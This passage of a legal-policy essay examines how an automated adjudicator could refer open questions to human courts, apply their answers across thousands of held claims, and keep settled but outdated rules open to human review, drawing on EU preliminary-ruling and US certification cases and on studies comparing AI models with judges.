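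Judges can also avoid an answer less openly, by relying on their own view of the facts. In a dispute over unofficial Arsenal football scarves, an English judge refused to apply the ruling he had requested because he thought the Court had contradicted his findings of fact. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also kept to its own view of the facts in a case about the transfer of a business, and no national court could correct it.

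An automated adjudicator could do the same by accident. It could copy the Court's rule about removed features word for word and still leave it with little effect by finding, in almost every case, that the buyer had agreed to the removal.

The machine's operator also has to change how a whole system works, whereas a judge only has to write one judgment. Governments face a similar task after losing a case, and they have a worse record than judges. Democracy Reporting International describes partial implementation and long delays after European court rulings as entrenched in several member states. The European Implementation Network's *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* includes "sham compliance" among its categories.

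### Later cases and closed ones

Judges who did not ask the question should also follow the answer, but they do so less consistently. Pivoda (2022) studied how national judges use the Court's past rulings in ordinary cases without a reference, and found that their practice varied greatly. Software would probably apply the rulings more uniformly, whether correctly or not.

National courts must also apply a preliminary ruling to events that happened before it. The Court of Justice explained in *Denkavit italiana* (1980) that an interpretation clarifies what a rule has meant since it came into force. Only the Court of Justice can limit this effect. It does so rarely, when people relied on another reading in good faith and the ruling would otherwise cause serious difficulties.

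Answers are harder to apply to cases that have already ended. *Kapferer* (2006) concerned a consumer who had sued a mail-order company over a prize. The Court held that EU law does not oblige a national court to set aside its rules on final judgments, even to correct a breach of EU law.

Decisions by public authorities are easier to reopen, but not by much. In *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), a Dutch authority had made a poultry exporter repay export subsidies. The exporter lost in a court of last instance, which did not make a reference. A later ruling in another case showed that the Dutch judges had misread the customs rules. The Court of Justice held that the authority had to reconsider its decision if:

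- national law allowed it to reopen the decision
- the decision had become final because of a judgment by a court of last instance
- that judgment rested on a misreading of EU law, and the court had not made a reference
- the exporter had complained to the authority immediately after learning of the later ruling

*Kempter* (2008) made these conditions somewhat easier to meet. The person affected need not have raised the point of EU law in the original case. EU law sets no fixed deadline for asking the authority to reconsider, although member states may set reasonable ones.

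Even so, the duty would help hardly anyone with a small claim. Suppose an automated benefits agency misread an EU rule in 900 files, and five of the claimants appealed as far as a court of last instance. EU law could require the agency to reconsider those five decisions. The other 895 claimants would depend on national law.

### Turning one answer into a rule for 3,380 claims

Suppose 3,380 claims are on hold and the Court of Justice has answered the question about the vacuum cleaner. The court has ruled that a seller who removes a feature after delivery breaks the rule unless the buyer agreed. No court appears to have published a method for putting such an answer into an automated adjudicator, so the following steps are a suggestion.

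The judge who adopted the question should draft the rule, because she knows what she asked and is responsible for the result. Engineers can then turn her draft into steps that the software follows, but she should approve those steps as well as the wording, after both sides have seen them.

The difficulty is the word "agreed". Suppose the files fall into these groups:

| How the update was installed | Claims | Result |
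|---|---|---|
| Automatically, overnight | 2,000 | Buyer wins |
| Buyer clicked "accept" on a notice that did not mention the maps | 1,180 | Unclear |
| Buyer clicked "accept" on a notice that said the maps would go | 200 | Seller wins |

An engineer who treated every click as agreement would decide 1,180 claims on a legal point that no judge had considered. At €100 a claim, this would save the seller €118,000. The judge should settle the point herself if the Court's reasoning makes the answer plain, and otherwise send a further question. Krommendijk found that national judges are reluctant to ask again and usually use the answer they have. Their reluctance is sensible in a single case, but less so when more than a thousand claims depend on one word.

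Sometimes the problem lies in the original request. In *Smallsteps*, a Dutch judge making their first reference asked what rights workers have when a business is sold under a deal prepared before its insolvency. Three years after the answer, the Dutch Supreme Court decided to ask further questions because it thought the first request had explained too little about Dutch insolvency law.

#### Testing how far the rule reaches

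Before the system uses the rule, judges should decide a sample of the files, perhaps 100 from each group, without seeing the system's results. Any disagreement would show where the system had misread the rule or the evidence. But all these files concern the same vacuum cleaner, and the system will later apply the rule to other products.

The judges should therefore also write test cases close to the ruling's limits. A seller might keep the maps but charge a monthly fee for them, or slow the machine down without removing anything. Another company might shut down the server that stored the maps. For each case, the judges would record whether the ruling covers it, does not cover it or leaves the point open. The system should apply the ruling only where the judges have marked it as covering the case. It should treat an open point as a new question and check it against the referral threshold.

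The rule also needs a record of its source and date. If the legislature amends the directive or the Court refines its ruling, the system should stop using the rule until a judge has checked it again.

#### Finding the old decisions

Suppose the system had already rejected 600 similar claims before anyone noticed that the law was unsettled. If it labelled those rejections provisional, it can reopen them automatically. If they are final judgments, EU law does not require the court to reopen them under *Kapferer*, so national legislation would have to provide for it.

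The system can find these claims in minutes if it recorded which rule decided each one. Without that record, someone would have to read old files and would be most likely to miss the claims that the system had described as ordinary defects. Once it has the list, the system should apply the tested rule to each file, tell both sides the proposed new result and let either side take an objection to a judge.

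Reopening all 600 claims would cost the seller at most €60,000, apart from interest and costs. The legislation would still need a cut-off, because businesses can't keep their accounts open indefinitely. The ordinary time limit for bringing such a claim would be a reasonable choice.

The operator should then publish how many claims each side won and why. If the judges' sample suggested that about 6% of buyers had agreed to the removal but the system found agreement in 90% of files, anyone could see that something had gone wrong. The Court of Justice rarely gets such information about its answers.

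### If the human court refuses to answer

How the system should respond to a refusal depends on the court's reason. If the court names a controlling precedent, the system should apply it after a judge has tested its scope, as with a new answer. If facts are missing or the request came too early, the system should complete the file and ask again. Alabama's supreme court once invited a bankruptcy court to do this after declining two of its three questions. In Europe, a national court whose request was inadmissible can usually correct and resubmit it.

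An unexplained refusal, like most of Ohio's, is harder to handle. The state judges may think the answer is obvious, be busy, or dislike the facts of the case. The system must not treat the refusal as approval of its own reading or record the question as settled.

A human judge of the referring court should decide the unanswered question for all the waiting claims and give reasons, much as a federal judge does when making an Erie guess. The system can then apply that decision provisionally. It should ask the higher court again if circumstances change, such as when the number of affected claims doubles or another court reaches the opposite result. In *Lindenberg*, the state court had suggested a second request, but the Sixth Circuit chose to guess. A system could prepare such a request as soon as the first was returned unanswered, and leave a judge to decide whether to send it.

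## Whether a human court should answer, and what referral misses

A human court gives the final answer in both existing procedures, and the referral system described so far copies them. But software may eventually answer some open questions as well as judges do, and its operator would then want to know why 3,380 buyers should wait for a court.

There are two possible reasons for having a human court answer new legal questions. The competence reason is that people answer open questions of law better than machines do. The authority reason is that answering an open question makes law, and only officials whom the public can hold to account should do that, however able the machine is. If machines became better than judges at answering these questions, only the authority reason would still apply.

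The two reasons can lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier example of 500 cases, each wrong decision costs €1,000, a referral costs €20,000, and there is a 30% chance that the court would disagree with the system. Now suppose that the system has the better argument in two out of three disagreements. If only competence matters, deciding without a referral has an expected loss of €50,000, because there is a 10% chance that the court would have corrected a mistake. Referring the question has an expected loss of €120,000, made up of €20,000 for the referral and €100,000 for the 20% chance that the court would replace a good answer with a worse one. The system should therefore decide the question itself.

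If authority matters, the court's answer is the law, and the system is wrong whenever it disagrees with the court. The formula for the referral threshold relies on this assumption. Deciding alone then has an expected loss of €150,000, and the system should refer the question.

### Why the existing procedures rest mainly on authority

Federal courts certify questions because a state's highest court has the authority to settle state law, not because federal judges are worse lawyers than state judges. Even if a federal judge has spent thirty years on a state's insurance law, she must follow the state supreme court's ruling over her own prediction. In most states, voters elect the judges of the highest court or decide whether to keep them, whereas the president appoints federal judges for life. If federal judges developed state law, the state's voters would have little influence over it.

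The *Foto-Frost* rule, which bars national courts from declaring EU measures invalid themselves, is the clearest European evidence that referral is about authority as well as accuracy. It binds even a judge who is certain that a measure is invalid, which would make little sense if the only worry were that the judge might be wrong. The judges in Luxembourg are jointly appointed by the member states' governments rather than elected, but the treaties give them the authority to decide whether EU measures are valid.

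Referral rests partly on the answering court's greater competence. In *Lehman Brothers*, the Supreme Court called New York's federal judges "outsiders" to Florida law, and the Court of Justice hears from governments that a local judge would never hear from. These advantages help explain when a referral is worthwhile, but not why the answer binds a judge who remains unconvinced.

Philosophers disagree about whether answering an open legal question makes law. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, 2023) sets out the main positions. Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard legal questions had one correct answer, though he denied that a computer could reach it. H. L. A. Hart thought that judges have to choose when existing law dictates no answer, and Joseph Raz compared judges in such cases to subordinate legislators. If Dworkin was right about the single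 answer but wrong about computers, competence at finding that answer should count for a great deal. If Hart or Raz was right, there is no answer to find, and what matters is who may choose. Chesterman concludes that for some questions, the answer may matter less than who is accountable for it.

### Six positions on machine judges

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues for letting machines answer. His premise is that only a judge's output matters, not the method behind it. He proposes giving the same tasks to a program and perhaps ten average human performers, then having a panel of experts evaluate the results without knowing which came from the program. A program that did at least as well as the average performer would be an adequate substitute. A program meant for a supreme court would have to match experienced appellate judges, not the average trial judge.

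The panel would evaluate opinions by how persuasive they were. Courts would first use the program to draft opinions and promote it to judge once human judges consistently adopted its drafts. Volokh extends the argument to judges who develop the law, though he accepts that this would probably require constitutional changes and that hacking is a serious danger. Under his approach, referral would be a temporary measure for machines that had not yet passed.

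The test works less well for open questions than for settled ones, because two excellent opinions on an open question can reach opposite results, much as the models' answers did in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study. A panel could admire both opinions, and someone would still have to choose between them. Volokh's program would choose the more persuasive one, but a small difference in persuasiveness is a weak reason to bind a whole state.

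Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, gives the strongest form of the authority reason. He calls bias and opacity "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solutions. The hard problem is whether a machine's rulings would be law in the full sense even if its reasoning matched a human judge's perfectly. A patient cares whether surgery succeeded, not who performed it, but the authority of law may depend on people having deliberated about it. Avery treats this as an open question. If he is right to worry, even a constitutional amendment appointing a machine might not give its rulings that authority.

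Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), start from the premise that automation changes what people want from courts. Because machines offer efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, they encourage "codified justice", which emphasizes standard treatment, over "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretion and moral judgment. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest effect in areas such as criminal justice and appeals. This change in preferences also creates a difficulty for Volokh, since a panel used to machine opinions might come to prefer them. Sending open questions to people would keep discretion where it matters most, but only as long as the public still valued it.

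Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, doubts that combining people and machines solves the problem. Human judges can respond to changing social norms when they apply a rule, whereas software applies what its designers or training data supplied earlier, perhaps in another place. Translating a rule into software also entrenches it in a new way, adding to the common law's tendency to follow the past. Her argument covers systems in which people hear appeals from a machine, so it would also apply to a system with referrals.

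According to Crootof's summary, the legal scholar Tim Wu expects courts to incorporate AI rather than give way to it. Referral fits this prediction well because machines would do the routine work inside an institution that people still run. Whether those people keep control depends on which questions reach them.

The founders of Arbitrus.ai regard human discretion as the problem. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) start from the premise that a contract is like a constitution for a very small country, and that ambiguity is its chief weakness. They argue that a predictable machine removes the ambiguity and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They ran their arbitrator on 100 hypothetical disputes and found no invented material, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the text. These figures are weak evidence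 of whether the results were right, and two of the three authors run the company.

The argument for letting the machine decide is strongest when two businesses knowingly choose it to interpret their own contract, because their consent gives it authority. The argument is much weaker for a buyer who clicked "accept" on a page of terms, and weaker still when the dispute depends on a statute that protects her from the seller.

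### What experiments with judges and models show

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided earlier. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The researchers used four versions, varying whether the materials made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o act more like a judge failed.

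This result bears on competence, but its meaning depends on what good judging is. If judges should simply follow precedent, the model did better than they did. Posner and Saran think the judges' flexibility is a strength. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes their passage on this with amusement. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o, so anyone who prefers the model's approach should also think students make better judges than professionals.

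A later experiment used a more mundane problem, whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident. The original version, summarized on the legal blog Conflict of Laws, tested whether federal judges decide differently under firm rules than under flexible standards. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) reports that the judges gave inconsistent answers and made occasional errors, while the AI models applied the rules without a mistake. This result also concerns competence, and it favors the machines. But the researchers counted every departure from the law as an error, although a flexible standard allows a judge some discretion.

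Salinas et al. (2026) found that when 16 American law professors compared answers to contract law students' questions, they preferred the AI's answers to those of fellow professors. According to Stanford University (2026), the professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons without knowing who had written each answer. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, against 12.06% of the human ones. The study is close to Volokh's test, except that the professors were judging explanations of doctrine for students rather than decisions in cases.

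*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72% on factual correctness and less than 40% on legal reasoning, and their written judgments cited provisions that did not exist. One examiner said the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably do better, so these results are weak support for a permanent rule that people must answer referred questions.

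None of these studies looks separately at questions that existing law leaves open. A choice-of-law exercise with a correct answer shows only how well a machine handles cases it would decide itself rather than refer to a court.

The experiment that matters most for authority asked AI models whether a seller who has promised goods to one buyer should break the promise when another offers more, if the first buyer receives full compensation. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 such decisions by five AI systems. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the promise every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Able lawyers have argued both sides for decades, so neither figure shows a lack of skill. But a court that bought one model instead of the other would also be choosing a view of when promises should be kept, and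 its purchasing department might be the one to make that choice.

Judges gave both reasons in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, for which Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. Some questioned machines' competence, doubting that a machine could notice when logic was leading to an unjust result. One judge suggested that society might insist, as a matter of principle, that a human decide whether to take children from their families: "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better." The judges were more relaxed about AI deciding a £500 dispute over a used car. One also thought that attitudes might change after 15 years of automated decisions, much as Re and Solow-Niederman predict.

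Eric Posner takes a similar view of close cases. The University of Chicago Law School quotes him as saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". For an open question, this is a better argument for referral than any test score so far, because it holds even if the machine is good at law.

### The emery wheel

A referral threshold also leaves a problem of authority unsolved, because it triggers referral only where the law has a gap. Accountable judges are responsible for settled rules as well, and some settled rules become wrong.

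In *Mason v. American Emery Wheel Works* (1957), an emery wheel broke apart and injured a man in Mississippi. He sued the manufacturer, a Rhode Island company, in federal court. Mississippi's supreme court had held in 1928 that a manufacturer was not liable for negligence to someone who had not bought the product from it. The trial judge applied that rule and dismissed the case. By then almost every other state had abandoned the rule, following a 1916 New York decision about a car with a defective wheel.

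An automated adjudicator in Mississippi in 1957 would have found no open question, because the state's highest court had decided a case with similar facts in 1928 and nobody had overruled it. The suggested 5% minimum for the chance of disagreement would not have applied, because the system could cite controlling precedent. Several models would have given the same answer. The judges who audit non-referrals would also have passed the file, since they look for open questions that the system missed. The system could have rejected ten thousand injured workers' claims in this way while applying Mississippi law correctly.

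The federal appeals court noticed that in 1954 Mississippi's judges had discussed the modern rule favorably in a case that did not require them to adopt it. The appeals court predicted that they would now adopt it, and let Mason's claim proceed. Mississippi's supreme court abandoned the old rule in 1966.

Software could search for such hints, including critical remarks in later opinions and the number of states that have abandoned the rule. Warnings based on these hints would be useful, but they would also flag many old rules that still work well. North Carolina's 1973 insurance rule, which the Fourth Circuit rightly followed, would be flagged because California has rejected a similar one.

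Better legal skills may make the problem worse. A model that follows precedent regardless of the human consequences, as GPT-4o did in the war crimes test, will apply a bad rule more faithfully than a judge would. Models also disagree less among themselves than humans do. In Patel and colleagues' study of what is "reasonable", the human and model answers had different distributions on 23 of 25 questions, though they were almost completely separate on only four. When a few trial judges resist a rule, a higher court can see from their opinions that the rule may be flawed. A uniform system would produce no such opinions.

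Software can discourage judges from departing from past cases even when they still make the decision. Chesterman and colleagues describe Chinese systems that issue an "abnormal judgment warning" when a judge's proposed result differs significantly from earlier ones. Such warnings may catch careless or corrupt decisions, but the judges who let Mason's claim proceed would also have received one.

Legislatures can also change settled rules, and their elected members have more right to do so than any judge. But Mississippi's legislature had left this rule alone for 29 years. Injured workers are a small group, and most people don't learn that a rule like this exists until it defeats their claim.

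### Asking about a settled rule again

In *Wünsche* (1986), the European Court of Justice held that a national court may refer a settled question again if it offers new considerations that could lead to a different answer. The national court may not use the new reference to attack the validity of the earlier ruling.

The Court does sometimes change its mind. After the Second World War, the Belgian authorities seized a German coffee company's Belgian business, so two unrelated companies came to own the trademark HAG. In 1974 the Court held that the Belgian owner could not use the trademark to keep the German company's coffee out. When Belgian coffee later arrived in Germany, the German Federal Court of Justice referred the reverse question, whether the German owner could block the imports. In *HAG II* (1990), the Court said it had to reconsider its earlier ruling and held that the German owner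 could.

National judges can also ask again because they find an answer unacceptable. In *Taricco* (2015), the Court told Italian judges to disregard time limits that prevented the punishment of serious VAT fraud. Italy's Constitutional Court then made a second reference, arguing that this could violate the principle that criminal law must be clear in advance. In 2017 the Court accepted that the judges need not disregard the time limits where doing so would breach that principle.

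American certification offers much less, because most states accept only questions without a controlling precedent. Under that condition, a federal court today could not ordinarily certify the question in *Mason* to the state court, the only court that can overrule the old decision, though oddly it might still predict that the state court would overrule it.

Some state rules leave ways around this. A federal court can sometimes certify a point that only lower state courts have settled, or argue that an old precedent is no longer "clear" after later decisions. Oregon's judges say they will not "ordinarily" reconsider their own precedents, which leaves room for exceptions.

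A better model comes from within Florida's own courts. Under a rule from 1886, an injured person who was even slightly at fault could recover no damages. A state appeals court refused to follow the rule and sent the question to Florida's supreme court. In *Hoffman v. Jones* (1973), the supreme court held that the lower court could not overrule the precedent but could send up the question and explain why the rule should change. It then replaced the rule, so that an injured person's fault reduced the damages instead of eliminating them.

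An automated adjudicator could follow the same procedure. It would apply the settled rule, label the decision provisional, and pass the argument for changing the rule to a human judge. It would never depart from the rule on its own. It would need a way to identify rules that deserve a judge's attention.

### Letting a party argue for change

Either party could also have a right to tell a human judge that the law is settled but should change. The party would name the rule and say what is wrong with it, and the judge would decide whether to send the question to a higher court. American federal rules already protect lawyers who make a serious argument for reversing existing law.

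Suppose that one party used this right in 1% of a million claims a year. If a judge spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 requests, reading them would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a year of one judge's work. The system could reduce this by grouping requests that challenge the same rule. Higher courts would see only the few requests that passed this first review.

The number of requests could easily be much larger, since a language model can write a plausible attack on any precedent in seconds. Letting another model screen them would reward good writing. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 model configurations as judges to see how far advocates' arguments swayed them, and Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports research in which every major model tested was open to persuasion. People should screen the requests, and the system should only sort them.

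The people a bad rule hurts most may never use their right to request a referral, and this weakness is harder to fix. Defendants in debt cases, for example, rarely respond at all. A debt collector handles thousands of claims and can wait for one whose facts make its preferred change look fair. It can also settle with any debtor who has a promising argument against a rule it likes. Most requests would then come from collectors, who need less help than debtors do.

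### Hearing settled cases at random

The other addition would send a random selection of cases governed by settled rules to a human judge for a full hearing. She would hear each dispute as if no machine existed, rather than check whether the system had missed an open question. She would apply the settled rule and report if she thought a higher court should reconsider it.

If one claim in every thousand received a two-hour hearing, a system with a million claims a year would need 1,000 hearings, or 2,000 hours. A rule used to decide 5,000 of those claims would have a 99% chance of coming before a judge at least once during the year, while a rule used to decide 200 would have about an 18% chance.

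Random selection reaches people who would never file a request, and it uses sympathy, the trait that distinguished the judges from GPT-4o. A judge who feels sympathy for the man with the emery wheel may wonder why it matters that the wheel reached him through a shop rather than directly from the manufacturer. But sympathy can also mislead her. A time limit looks cruel in almost every case where it defeats a good claim, although it protects people from having to answer for events they can no longer prove.

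A higher court may also learn very little from one hearing. If neither side has a lawyer, nobody will tell the judge that other states have abandoned the rule, and she may apply it as routinely as the machine would. The court could appoint a lawyer to argue for change in a smaller number of hearings. At €2,000 a case, 100 such hearings a year would cost €200,000, and a higher court would probably learn more from them than from 1,000 hearings without argument.

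If the judge refers the question to a higher court and that court changes the rule, the system should reopen every provisional decision that relied on the old rule. Otherwise, the selected party would get a better result than those who lost under the bad rule merely because the computer happened to select that party's case.

If a court can afford only one addition, it should choose the right to argue for changing a rule, because a higher court needs somebody to explain what is wrong with it. The exception is claims that most people never respond to, such as debt collection and evictions. Few people would use the right in those cases, so the court should instead spend the money on hearings in randomly chosen cases, with an appointed lawyer.
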